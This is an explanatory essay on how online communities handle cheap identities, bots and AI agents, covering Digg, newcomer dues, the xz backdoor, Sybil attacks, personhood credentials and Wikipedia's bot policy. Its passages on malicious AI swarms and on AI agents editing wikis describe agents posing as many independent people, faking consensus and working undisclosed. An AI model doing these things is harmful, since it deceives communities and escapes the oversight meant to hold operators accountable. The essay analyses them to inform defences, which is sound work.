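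Starting a new community of people may be getting harder. Kevin Rose, who founded the link-sharing site Digg, bought it back in 2025 with Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian. Fortune (2025) reported that they planned to have AI do the "grunt work" of running the site while people built communities. An open beta began on 14 January 2026 and closed two months later, according to TechSpot (2026). Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, said that bots had arrived in unprecedented numbers.

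Bots were probably one cause of the failure, but the evidence comes mainly from Digg itself. Digg also admitted in its closure letter, *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next*, that it had underestimated how attached people were to their existing communities: "Network effects aren't just a moat, they're a wall." Its official account said the same day that it had not found the right "product-market fit", according to Daily Dot. A user writing for Set Side B rejected the emphasis on bots and complained about Digg's own use of AI for moderation and summaries. Digg also deleted everybody's posts without warning when it closed, so members had nothing to take elsewhere. It later returned as an AI-powered news aggregator (Perez, *Digg relaunches as an AI news aggregator after previous reboot failed*).

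The two explanations may be connected. An established site has regulars who recognise one another and can outvote a moderate number of bots, but on a new site bots may outnumber people from the first week. If that is common, people unhappy with Reddit will have fewer places to go, and the company will have less reason to listen to them.

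## Why do sanctions fail when new identities are cheap?

Banning the bots on a site like Digg achieves little if their operators can open new accounts the same afternoon. The ban takes away only the old account's name, which hurts only if that name was worth something. People can come back too, as the student behind Mr. Bungle did on LambdaMOO within days of losing his account.

Many communities respond by distrusting newcomers, because this makes an established name valuable. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses how effective this defence can be and its drawbacks. In one of its examples, a girl calling herself Kim spent months deceiving an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies. When the truth came out, many parents stopped posting. The rest agreed to let a coordinator check that they had premature babies, and the suspicion put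 off some honest newcomers.

### A model in which newcomers pay dues

In Friedman and Resnick's model, a large number of players meet in random pairs, once per period. Each player either cooperates or defects (cheats), without knowing what the other will do. A player's payoff depends on both choices:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **Player defects** | 2 | 0 |

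This is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. At the end of each period, a share α of the players leaves and is replaced by newcomers. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but players can change their names for free, and nobody can tell a renamed player from a newcomer.

If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had cheated in the previous period. Cheaters would lose more from one period of punishment than they had gained by cheating. When players can change names freely, this fails because a cheater returns as a newcomer and everyone cooperates with them again.

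The players could threaten to stop cooperating forever as soon as anybody cheats, but this would keep them all honest only if nobody ever slipped. People press the wrong key or lose their connection in the middle of a game, and a few enjoy causing trouble. In a large group, something like this happens in almost every period, so cooperation would collapse almost immediately.

A sturdier arrangement is to make newcomers accept worse treatment at first. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects. Players of the same status cooperate with each other. Newcomers who accept this become veterans in the next period. If a player breaks these rules, everyone defects against that name, so the player does best to take a new name and start again as a newcomer.

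Real communities usually make milder demands of newcomers. Some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping, but shipped to established buyers at once. When people traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first and hope the other would send one back.

Suppose that a tenth of the players are new in each period (α = 0.1), that the population is very large, and that mistakes are rare enough to ignore. A veteran who is thinking of cheating can then compare the gain with the cost:

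1. Cheating gains the veteran 1 now.
2. A veteran who doesn't cheat has a 90% chance of meeting another veteran next period, which pays 1, and a 10% chance of meeting a newcomer, which pays 2. The average is 1.1.
3. A veteran who cheats and takes a new name has a 90% chance of meeting a veteran, which now pays −1, and a 10% chance of meeting another newcomer, which pays 1. The average is −0.8.
4. Restarting therefore costs 1.9 next period. There is a 10% chance that the player leaves before then and never pays, which reduces the expected cost to 1.71. This is more than 1, so cheating doesn't pay.

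These dues are higher than necessary. Friedman and Resnick analyse a version in which a random public signal determines whether veterans charge dues in a given period. In this example, veterans would charge them about 58% of the time. The expected loss from cheating is then exactly 1, so a cheat does no better or worse than an honest player. Players average about 0.95 per period, compared with 0.91 if veterans always charge dues and 1 if everybody always cooperates.

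No other rule can do much better. Friedman and Resnick proved that when α is below 0.3, the population is large, and there are a few mistakes or malicious players, no equilibrium gives an average payoff noticeably above 1 − α/(2 − α). (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single player gains by deviating.) In the example, this limit is 0.947. It falls to 0.889 if a fifth of the players are new in each period, so the problem is worse in communities with high turnover.

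The proof shows that veterans must do better than newcomers by a certain margin, or somebody would cheat and start again under a new identity. The least wasteful way to create that margin is for veterans to cheat newcomers, since the veterans gain part of what the newcomers lose. Allowing this only after a period in which somebody had cheated would be kinder, but it would spare few newcomers in a large population, because somebody slips up in nearly every period.

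*The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005) reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which successful strategies spread through a population. Players who check a partner's reputation before deciding whether to help must help strangers less than half of the time if they are to defeat cheats who constantly change their names.

### What if dues cost an operator less?

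Friedman and Resnick assume in their model that dues burden everyone equally, which is doubtful when some newcomers are AI agents. Much of what communities ask of newcomers is tedious, such as fixing typos, waiting, and putting up with brusque replies. A person has to endure the tedium, whereas an agent's operator pays for some computing and may never read the replies.

In the example above, suppose an operator still gains 1 when its agent cheats, but loses a different amount than a person would by restarting under a new name. Because there is a 10% chance of leaving before taking that loss, cheating is worthwhile whenever the loss is below 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A person loses 1.9 by restarting, so cheating becomes worthwhile for an operator who minds the dues less than about 58% as much as a person does. Feldman and Chuang's formula gives the same threshold, although they studied repeated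 meetings between the same partners. In that setting, cooperation survives only if the loss from taking a new identity is greater than the gain from cheating divided by the chance of another round.

A community could raise its dues, but that would burden honest people too. If dues burden an operator only a tenth as much as a person, dues high enough to deter the operator would impose a burden of about 11 on a person. A person in the example stays for ten periods on average and can expect to gain about 10 from cooperating, so no sensible person would join if the dues were pure effort that benefits nobody.

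This argument applies to dues in time and effort, but not to dues in money, which cost an operator as much as anyone else. Useful work is a better form of dues than pointless work, because the community keeps the results even if the agent later cheats.

Another weakness of dues, unrelated to AI, is that they deter a player from cheating only if the gain is small enough, which in the example means less than 1.71. Someone who expects to gain far more from a single betrayal can patiently accept the dues and still come out ahead.

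### The xz backdoor

This happened to xz, a free compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful changes. The following spring, accounts with names such as Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list that progress was too slow, and pressed the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby project and mentioned long-term mental health problems. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and by 2023 was publishing new versions of xz.

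In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor, which would have let the attacker run commands on many of the computers that installed it. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by chance in late March while investigating why remote logins were taking half a second too long. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

The accounts that had pressed Collin had almost no history elsewhere and soon fell silent, which is why they look like sock puppets. Nobody has publicly established who ran them or who Jia Tan was. Jia Tan had to build a good record before Collin would hand over any control of the code, but strangers with almost no record could make a tired volunteer believe that users were losing patience.

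An operator with many agents could build up trusted accounts in hundreds of projects and then betray whichever project turned out to be most valuable. As far as anyone knows, people carried out the xz attack, so it doesn't show whether agents could keep up such a deception for two years.

### One operator with many accounts

A cheat escaping a ban needs only one new identity at a time. The accounts that pressed Collin show that when identities are easy to create, having many at once can also be useful. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur used that name for an attack in which one party presents many identities to a system that expects each to be a separate party. The name comes from a book about a woman with multiple personalities.

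Douceur was writing about computer networks that keep copies of a file on several machines, so that no single machine can lose or corrupt it. This is no protection if one attacker is behind all the machines. Without a central authority to certify identities, the network has two ways to tell the participants apart, and neither is reliable:

- **Tests.** The network can set each participant a task that uses up computing power or storage. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can still pass as ten participants. The tests also have to happen at the same time, or the attacker can pass one and then use the same machine for the next.
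- **Vouching.** The network can admit anyone whom enough existing members vouch for. But if three members are enough, an attacker who gets three false identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others.

Douceur concluded that without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible, except under conditions that a large network can't realistically meet. The same reasoning applies to communities that test newcomers by giving them work, because an operator who can afford to run a thousand agents can have all of them do the work.

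When new accounts are easy to create, a few attackers can do much more damage. Suppose a community's voting rules are safe as long as fewer than a third of the accounts are dishonest. If the community has 20 honest members with one account each, it takes ten dishonest accounts to endanger it. Those could belong to ten people or to one operator.

### AI swarms and false consensus

Operators of older bot networks had trouble making many accounts look independent. The accounts tended to post similar text at similar times, which made them fairly easy to detect. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026, that language models are removing this difficulty. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt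 to people's reactions, need little human supervision, and can operate on several platforms. Each account could have its own slang, posting schedule and history.

The most important danger to a self-governing community is false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, which is reasonable only if those others made up their minds separately. An operator who could fake agreement on a Wikipedia talk page might decide what an article says without persuading anybody.

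Most of this is still a forecast. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, used human staff to run an influence operation on Twitter. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or voter turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues think AI could overcome the limits on cost and speed that held such operations back. But the lack of a detectable effect could also mean that such campaigns are less persuasive than people fear, in which case making them cheaper would matter less.

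Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, report no clear evidence yet of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect operations that combine people and AI to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and judgement. Such an operation could harm a small community. One person who understands its quarrels, helped by 20 agents, could outnumber the regulars in most discussions.

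Schroeder, Cha and colleagues recommend that platforms look for signs of coordination, which doesn't require judging whether each post is true. But genuine grassroots campaigns also produce bursts of similar posts, and attackers can train their agents to imitate these campaigns. Platforms may also be reluctant to search thoroughly, since false accounts raise the activity figures that their revenue depends on. Once members know that swarms exist, they can dismiss real people who disagree with them as bots.

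### Charging for entry

A community can charge money for new identities. Friedman and Resnick show that, in their model, an entry fee can replace dues, the poor treatment newcomers would otherwise have to accept, because anyone who cheats and restarts has to pay again. The money goes to someone else, so it isn't lost the way wasted effort is.

Entry fees are hard to set because people value money differently. Friedman and Resnick consider wealthy players who mind losing a given sum only a hundredth as much as poor ones. With the numbers from the earlier example, the fee has to be about 111 to stop the wealthy players from cheating. A poor player, whose whole stay is worth about 10, wouldn't pay that. A lower fee would let the poor players in but wouldn't stop the wealthy ones from cheating.

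The discussion site MetaFilter has tried charging new members a small fee. Its founder, Matt Haughey, had at times limited registration to 20 people a day. When he once turned invitations off, people began trading accounts on eBay, where he saw an invitation sell for $100. In November 2004 he let anyone join for a one-time fee of $5, and more people joined that month than in any other. New members also had to wait a week and post three comments before they could start a discussion on the main page.

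Haughey told Pileggi, Morrison and Bruckman that the fee was "mostly a disincentive for spammers and jerks of the internet" (*Deliberate Barriers to User Participation on MetaFilter*). Members agreed that it worked and credited it with raising the quality of discussion. But Pileggi and colleagues interviewed only 11 members and received 123 usable answers when they asked on the site why people had paid. Everybody who answered had joined, so the study can't show how many worthwhile people the fee kept out. It also can't separate the fee's effect from that of the waiting period or the moderators.

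At $5 each, a thousand accounts cost $5,000. A spammer who earns a few cents from each account before a moderator removes it would lose money at that price, but a political campaign could easily afford it. The trade on eBay also shows a weakness of dues in general. If members can sell established accounts, an attacker can buy a good reputation without ever having been a newcomer.

### Requiring an account

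Many wikis let people edit without registering, which vandals exploit. An obvious remedy is to require everyone to create an account, which is free and takes a minute or two. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 Wikia wikis that did so, comparing the eight weeks before and after the change.

After a typical wiki began requiring accounts to edit, edits that somebody later undid fell from 44 a week to 10, or 77%. But edits that nobody undid also fell, from 617 to 409, or 34%. The wiki lost about six of these edits for every bad one it avoided. People who already had accounts also contributed less, although they could edit as before. Hill and Shaw's explanation is that unregistered visitors give regular members something to respond to and improve.

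The number of new account holders rose by 22% on average, but mainly because a few wikis had large increases. More wikis had a decrease than an increase. So most of the people who had been editing without an account evidently left when they were required to register.

An edit can be bad even if nobody undoes it. The administrators also chose when to make the change, perhaps during a wave of vandalism that would have passed anyway. Hill and Shaw allowed for each wiki's own trend, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The fall in lasting edits is large enough that the policy probably did more harm than good on most of these wikis, where undoing a bad edit takes seconds. It would make more sense for a project like xz, where a single bad contribution can do lasting harm.

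Requiring registration may be an even worse trade-off when some participants are AI agents. An agent can fill in a form with almost no effort, so the requirement could drive away casual human contributors while automated accounts register and carry on.

### One identifier per person

A ban would be harder to escape if each person could have only one identity. Websites could enforce this by checking everybody's legal identity, as South Korea required large websites to do until its Constitutional Court struck down the law in 2012. But such checks expose people who have good reasons to hide who they are. Friedman and Resnick give the example of support groups for people with AIDS, whose members may not want their employers or relatives to find out.

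Their alternative is an identifier that a person can get only once but that doesn't reveal who the person is. They explain it with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real signature.
2. A trusted intermediary checks the signature and makes sure that this person hasn't applied before.
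3. The intermediary signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies this signature onto the letter inside.
4. The applicant takes out the letter and shows it to the community as proof that the pseudonym is their only one.

The intermediary knows that the person has a pseudonym but not which one. Software can do the same with a form of encryption called a blind signature. In the model, this restores almost complete cooperation because members distrust anyone without such an identifier, so everyone gets one.

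Somebody still has to decide how widely each identifier applies. If a single identifier covered every online marketplace, a cheat couldn't start over by moving from one to another. But a person who sells both sex toys and children's toys might not want customers to connect the two.

*Personhood credentials* (2024) develops the idea as a response to AI. A personhood credential lets its holder prove to a website that they are a person without revealing anything else. An issuer may give each eligible person only one, and holders must be able to use websites under pseudonyms that can't be linked. The issuer takes the place of Douceur's central authority, so it has considerable power over who can take part. If a website accepts credentials from five issuers, one person may be able to collect five of them.

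A credential can work as intended and still fail to stop a Sybil attack, as happened at the blockchain project Idena. Idena tried to give each person a single identity by having all participants solve puzzles at the same time, so that nobody could take the test twice. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows the experiment from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Idena verified real people, but hidden pools of them soon formed. "Puppeteers" controlled most of the pools and at best paid the members to keep proving that they were unique.

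Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to let others use their identities. That may hold for an identity that people need for much of their lives, such as the one they use at a bank. Idena's participants had less to lose. A credential that many websites require would probably be harder to rent, but losing it would also be a much more serious punishment.

Limiting each person to one identifier for life makes mistaken bans more harmful, because people expelled unfairly can't return under another name, as they could on LambdaMOO. Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, accepts this drawback and argues that communities with lasting identities need appeals, penalties that can expire, and a way to recover lost accounts.

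### Identifiers for agents and checks on suspected bots

A personhood credential doesn't prove that its holder writes the posts, because the holder can let an AI agent use the account. This may not matter if the community mainly wants to stop one operator from casting a hundred votes, but it matters a great deal to members who came to talk to people.

Agents that take part openly could have their own identifiers, but an identifier that covers only the agent achieves little, because after a ban the operator can register another agent as easily as another account. Noema's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* argues that websites will have to verify that a morally and legally accountable person is somewhere behind each agent. In Makridis's proposal, an operator gives an agent a credential with a budget, a defined purpose and an expiry date, and serious misuse by the agent damages the operator's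 standing.

This would make bans effective against operators who register their agents. Other operators could still pass their agents off as people, unless the community distrusts every account that has neither an agent identifier nor a personhood credential. Companies are also a problem, because a person has only one body to verify but can set up any number of companies to act as operators.

In 2026 Reddit began asking accounts it suspects of being bots to show that a person is behind them. Most users never face this check, so it should drive away far fewer people than checking everyone would. But it depends on Reddit noticing suspicious behaviour, which the operator of a swarm would try to avoid, and Reddit will also suspect some innocent people.

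Passing the check also shows only that somebody was available to pass it. One person could pass it for 20 accounts, and Reddit has long allowed people to have more than one. Limiting everyone to one account would prevent this, but many people use a second account to ask about an illness or a divorce without their friends finding out.

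## What did scripted bots teach before AI agents arrived?

Wikipedia has long allowed bots to take part under their own names, so most operators have little reason to hide them, whereas Reddit has to look for bots that pass as people. Wikipedia's scripted bots undo vandalism, repair links, import census data and report people who break the rules. Geiger (2011), in a chapter of *Critical Point of View*, reported that 17 of the 20 most active accounts on the English edition were bots, and that bots made about 16% of its edits.

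In November 2006, a Wikipedia administrator called Tawker entered AntiVandalBot, a program he ran, in the election for the Arbitration Committee. Its candidate statement said, "I have no intelligence, I am only lines of code". Candidates needed 1,000 edits, a requirement the bot easily met. When another editor removed the statement, Tawker had the bot put it back, then denied that he was behind this and hinted that the bot had become self-aware. Some editors played along and others were annoyed. The joke depended on treating the bot as somebody in its own right, whereas Wikipedia's rules hold operators responsible for everything their bots do.

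### How Wikipedia's bot policy works

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in May 2024, bots on the English edition go through the following process:

1. **Separate account.** The operator opens an account whose name makes clear that a program is editing, usually by ending in "Bot". Its user page names the operator.
2. **Stated task.** The operator describes exactly what the bot will do and how fast, and links to discussions in which other editors agreed that they wanted it. A completely new task usually needs a new request.
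3. **Review.** The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers with technical experience, examines the request. Anyone else can comment.
4. **Trial.** The group typically allows a short run first, during which the operator checks the bot's edits and repairs any mistakes. If this goes well, the group approves the task.
5. **Speed limit.** A bot normally makes no more than 20 edits a minute, and slower is better when the work isn't urgent.
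6. **Ways to stop it.** Many bots have a stop button that other editors can press. Any administrator can also block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task.
7. **An operator who answers for it.** The operator must reply to complaints promptly and politely, and repair whatever the bot damages.

The policy is strict because bots can edit much faster than people, other editors look less closely at each one's edits, and a faulty bot can do a lot of damage. Volunteers couldn't check every edit as it came in, so the community does most of its checking before a bot starts running. Approved bots usually get a "flag" that hides their edits from the standard list of recent changes. This saves other editors' attention but can let a fault go unnoticed.

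Bots generally can't make changes that depend on context unless a person supervises them. This rules out even spelling corrections, since the "mistake" may be part of a quotation or a surname. Undoing vandalism also depends on context, but editors can allow bots to do it by agreeing to accept some rate of errors.

Some bots have an administrator's powers, such as blocking accounts. Only an administrator may run one, and if the operator loses that position, the bot normally loses its powers at the same time. This prevents people from using a bot to get powers that the community has refused them.

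The policy also covers people who edit like bots. Somebody who makes hundreds of careless edits in an hour has to stop, whether or not they used a program. Editors therefore don't need to prove that a machine was involved before dealing with the damage.

Other projects have managed with fewer rules. Fedora, a version of Linux, lets people run bot accounts if they publish their contact details and describe what the bot does. In *please document bot account policy*, mattdm asked the project to write this rule down properly. If a bot causes immediate problems, the people who prepare Fedora's releases can disable it.

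Both systems rely on operators to disclose their bots. Nobody can review a bot whose operator never mentions it, as editors found with some AI agents in 2026. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) describes one example, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist.

### The quarrel over HagermanBot

Wikipedia has had some form of group for approving bots since 2004, but some of its expectations of bots came out of later disputes. The best documented dispute began over signatures. Editors are supposed to sign their comments on discussion pages by typing four tildes, which the software turns into a name and a time. Many forget, and other editors used to add the missing signatures by hand.

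In December 2006 an editor called Hagerman launched HagermanBot to sign comments automatically. Tawker, a member of the approvals group, had approved it in about a day, and no other editors had joined the discussion. It signed 790 comments on its first day and made more edits that month than any human editor.

Some people were embarrassed when the bot corrected them at once, before they could sign their comments themselves. An editor called Sensemaker signed by typing "-Sensemaker", which the bot didn't recognise, so it kept adding a second signature. Hagerman agreed to exempt Sensemaker, then changed his mind when somebody pointed out that a typed name doesn't show when the comment was made.

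Hagerman's supporters argued that the bot only enforced a guideline everybody had already accepted, so anyone who objected should try to change the guideline. Their opponents replied that a program adding every missing signature was quite different from people occasionally adding one. Geiger compares bots to speed bumps, an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour. Unlike a police officer, who can wave an ambulance through, a speed bump slows ambulances as much as it slows reckless drivers.

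Another editor, Rich Farmbrough, thought Hagerman was right about the guideline but should let people opt out anyway, because operators needed a "bots are better behaved than people" mentality. Hagerman agreed the next day. Soon afterwards, PocKleanBot prompted Farmbrough to create a tag for pages that cooperating bots should leave alone. PocKleanBot's operator had started it without approval, and it sent editors unrequested messages about articles that needed cleaning up. Wikipedia promptly banned it.

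Geiger reports that the approvals group later required bots that deliver newsletters to offer an opt-out. By 2024, the written policy only encouraged this. An opt-out suited HagermanBot because a few unsigned comments do little harm, but it would be useless for a bot that undoes vandalism, because vandals would opt out.

The policy now warns that when a few people reach agreement on a quiet page, the wider community often objects later, as happened with HagermanBot. More thorough discussion beforehand might have helped, although many objectors may not have known they cared about signatures until the bot began correcting theirs.

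### Do bots fight each other?

Wikipedia's bots have many operators, so one bot may undo another's work. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) measured how often this happened in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. It counted reverts, in which one account undoes another's edit by restoring an earlier version of the page. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the ten years, while the average for humans was three. The bot average was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese.

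Bots edited far more than people, which accounts for much of the difference, and reverts were a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. But bots were more likely than people to respond to a revert with a revert of their own. They typically took about a month to respond, so an exchange could go on for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots interacted as unpredictably and inefficiently as humans, probably because their operators had no formal way to coordinate.

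Newspapers widely reported that Wikipedia's bots were fighting each other. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) then examined the bots' activity. It identified 561,936 reverts between bots in the articles of seven language editions from 2001 to 2016. In 94% of cases the reverted bot didn't revert back, and the median time between an edit and its revert was 62 days, a long delay if the bots were fighting.

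One supposed fight between bots involved a Wikipedia redirect, which sends readers from an alternative title to the right article. In February 2009 an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States by adding spaces around the dash in its title, and Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. Both bots ran the same code for this task, and only the two editors might have disagreed, although in the database it looks like one bot undoing another's work.

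The largest apparent attack was also routine. Over 20 days in March 2013, Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots. It was removing links between language editions from individual Wikipedia articles because a central database, Wikidata, now held them. Addbot's operator had got approval from the communities concerned before starting.

Maintenance of redirects and links between language editions made up 95.8% of the reverts in articles. Geiger and Halfaker estimate that at most 4% were real conflicts, and probably about 0.5%. Two examples show how such conflicts arose:

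- Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote its links in a long form, which FrescoBot shortened. Mathbot then restored the long form in its next daily update. This went on from April 2010 to October 2012 before anybody noticed, and Mathbot's operator then fixed it.
- In July 2016 a bug caused CyberBot II to delete parts of references it was meant to repair. AnomieBOT kept restoring them, and the two reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages. Several editors told CyberBot II's operator, who switched it off and fixed the bug.

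Wikipedians had already found and resolved every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined. Both researchers were long-standing Wikipedia volunteers, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, so they had some reason to defend Wikipedia's system. They sorted most reverts by the short descriptions that operators program their bots to leave. These descriptions can be wrong. For example, CyberBot II described its edits as rescuing sources while it was deleting them. But the researchers checked random samples of the edits themselves, and small errors wouldn't change the overall result.

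The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Tsvetkova and colleagues also traced most of the reverts to links between language editions, and thought the problem had ended when Wikidata took over those links in 2013. The studies differ mainly on what a revert means. Repeated reverts are a reasonable sign of a quarrel between people, but between bots they are hard to interpret without knowing what the bots were for.

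Counting reverts also misses arguments between people about what bots should do. After the dispute about the form of its links, Mathbot caused another about which pages it should list. Dozens of editors debated for two months and wrote 17,500 words before they agreed.

### What happened when ClueBot NG stopped?

A community can come to depend on its bots. ClueBot NG, one of English Wikipedia's busiest anti-vandalism bots, stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, each time for several days to several weeks. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these outages to study the bot's effect. Without it, the time it took to revert edits almost doubled. People and other programs reverted a smaller share of bad edits quickly, but they eventually caught the rest.

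This is fairly good evidence of the bot's effect, since its failure probably didn't change how vandals behaved. It suggests Wikipedia had enough other defences to survive the loss of an important bot, at least for a few weeks. The delay still mattered to readers, because on a page with steady traffic, almost twice as many people see vandalism that stays up almost twice as long.

The human volunteers also had to do the extra work and might not have kept it up indefinitely. Wikipedia's core bots page lists bots whose loss would noticeably disrupt the encyclopedia, and includes the question of whether anyone could take over if the operator disappeared. Responsibility works best when one identifiable person has it, but the community then depends on that person.

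### How automated rejection can drive newcomers away

A bot that removes vandalism within seconds removes good edits just as quickly when it makes a mistake. Suppose it checks 95,000 good edits a day and wrongly reverts only one in a thousand. It still makes 95 wrong reverts a day, or nearly 35,000 a year. An experienced editor can restore the edit and complain to the operator, but somebody who has just made their first edit may decide that they aren't welcome on Wikipedia.

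The number of people editing English Wikipedia grew exponentially from 2004 to 2007 and then began to fall. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker et al., 2013) argued that the decline was partly due to how the community had dealt with its growth. Editors had begun to reject more contributions from newcomers, including many who seemed to be acting in good faith, and those newcomers were leaving. The paper implicated the automated tools that editors used to reject contributions. It also found that the community's rules had become hard to change, especially for newcomers.

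Bots were only part of this, because some of the tools just show an editor a suspicious change and let the editor decide what to do. The editors may also have become stricter for reasons unrelated to software, and the tools then let them apply their standards faster.

Another possible explanation is that people had found something else to do. The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's community newspaper, points out that the decline began around the time Facebook became hugely popular, but that other communities peaked later. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) reports that researchers tested the theory on 740 Wikia wikis and found a similar rise and decline, with similar explanations.

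This makes Facebook a less convincing explanation, but it also weakens the case against bots. Most of these wikis were small and probably had nothing like Wikipedia's anti-vandalism tools. If they drove newcomers away too, communities can do this without much automation.

Wikipedia has had some success in making newcomers feel more welcome. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) describes several attempts. Newcomers who were invited to the Teahouse, a page where they could ask experienced editors questions, were more likely to keep editing. Personal welcome messages slowed the decline in newcomers' editing, whereas generic invitations sped it up. In another experiment, newcomers whose edits had been reverted got randomly varied warnings, and the best wording depended on why the person had joined. A scripted bot can't find out why someone joined, so its standard message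 will suit some people better than others.

Reddit's AutoModerator creates a similar problem with less outside scrutiny. Each subreddit's moderators write their own AutoModerator rules, for example by listing words that cause it to remove a post or hold it for review. A list of words can't distinguish an insult from a complaint that quotes the insult. Adding words to the list catches more abuse but also more innocent posts.

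Moderators then have to correct the rules and reply to the people whose posts AutoModerator wrongly removed. These replies are part of the unpaid work that moderation logs don't record. AutoModerator probably still saves moderators far more time than it takes up, but the extra work is harder to see than the time saved. Its mistakes are also harder for other members to find than a Wikipedia bot's, because most subreddits keep their moderation logs private.

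### Do bots change how people work together?

If a bot takes over routine work, people have fewer reasons to talk to each other and may have fewer things to argue about. Earlier research on open-source projects by Wessel and colleagues mostly found disadvantages or no clear effect. *When Bots Join the Team* (Shi and Gong, 2026) summarises three of these studies. The 2018 study found no consistent gains in collaboration after projects adopted bots, and the 2021 study reported that developers often regarded bots' activity as noise. The 2022 study found that code-review bots led people to discuss proposed changes less, although projects also accepted changes faster.

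Shi and Gong had more encouraging results from 2,991 projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They examined each project for two years before and after it adopted its first bot. About 78% of the bots did technical chores. Dependabot, the most common, proposes updates to the other software a project uses. Another 20% had some part in decisions, for example by automatically accepting changes that met set conditions.

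The study compared the year before adoption with the year after:

- **Repeated collaboration rose.** A score for how far the same people stayed active from month to month went from 0.22 to 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1. It counted only humans, so the bots couldn't raise it just by being there.
- **Conflict fell.** The measure was the number of "cascades", in which contributors overwrite lines of code that somebody else has recently changed, at least twice within 30 days. For each month that a contributor was active, the average fell from 0.64 to 0.23.

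The conflict rate fell by 18% in the month of adoption alone. Projects with more bot activity also had less conflict, but this link disappeared once the analysis controlled for how often the same people worked together and how specialised they were. Shi and Gong therefore suggest that bots help by making it easier for people to organise themselves, as well as by reducing their workload.

However, the study had no comparison group of projects without bots. Conflict had been rising before adoption, and maintainers may have turned to a bot when conflict was at its worst and about to fall anyway. Shi and Gong reply that conflict fell below its earlier level and stayed there, which a temporary crisis wouldn't explain. But maintainers may also have introduced new rules or recruited more people when they adopted the bot.

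Part of the rise in collaboration may also reflect projects getting started. Shi and Gong give collaboration scores for 2,990 projects both before and after they adopted a bot. A project needs active human contributors to have a conflict rate, and the paper reports one for 2,868 projects after adoption but only 2,383 before. So about 600 projects seem to have had nobody working on them in the year before adoption, perhaps because they were new. If those projects scored zero for collaboration in that year, their first activity would account for part of the rise.

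Two programmers who overwrite the same line of code may be cooperating, like the bots that maintained Wikipedia's redirects. Somebody would have to read a sample of the cascades to find out how many were real disputes.

The findings are compatible with those of Wessel and colleagues, because people might comment less on each change and still work with the same collaborators for longer. Whether the lost discussion matters depends on what it contained. A project can do without reminders about formatting, but newcomers may learn a lot from an experienced programmer's explanation of why a change won't work.

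Shi and Gong studied only bots that follow fixed rules and don't hold conversations, and they call any extension of their findings to AI agents a conjecture. They attribute much of the bots' benefit to predictability, since people who have seen Dependabot a few times know what it will do next. An AI agent may handle the same request differently the next time, particularly if its operator has changed the instructions or the model developer has released a new version.

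## What happened when AI agents edited wikis?

Wikipedia's bot policy works when an operator comes forward and can state in advance what a program will do. Most of the AI agents that edited wikis in 2026 met neither condition. One account wrote encyclopedia articles and argued with the editors who blocked it. Agents run by OpenAI used other wikis as free places to leave text while they worked on something else.

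### English Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

When ChatGPT appeared, people began pasting its answers into Wikipedia articles. In 2023 the community thought a ban on AI would be too harsh, because some editors found AI useful. Volunteers instead founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, which looks for AI-written text and keeps a guide to its typical signs, such as promotional adjectives and invented references. Researchers at Princeton University estimated in October 2024 that about 5% of 3,000 new articles from that August were written with some help from AI.

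Deleting a Wikipedia article normally takes a week of discussion, while the article stays up. In August 2025 editors extended a faster procedure, speedy deletion, to AI-written articles that nobody seems to have reviewed before posting. The evidence has to be blatant, such as a leftover "Here is your Wikipedia article on". Wikipedia's information page on large language models describes the conditions as fairly technical and seldom met, so editors still deal with most AI-written articles in slower ways.

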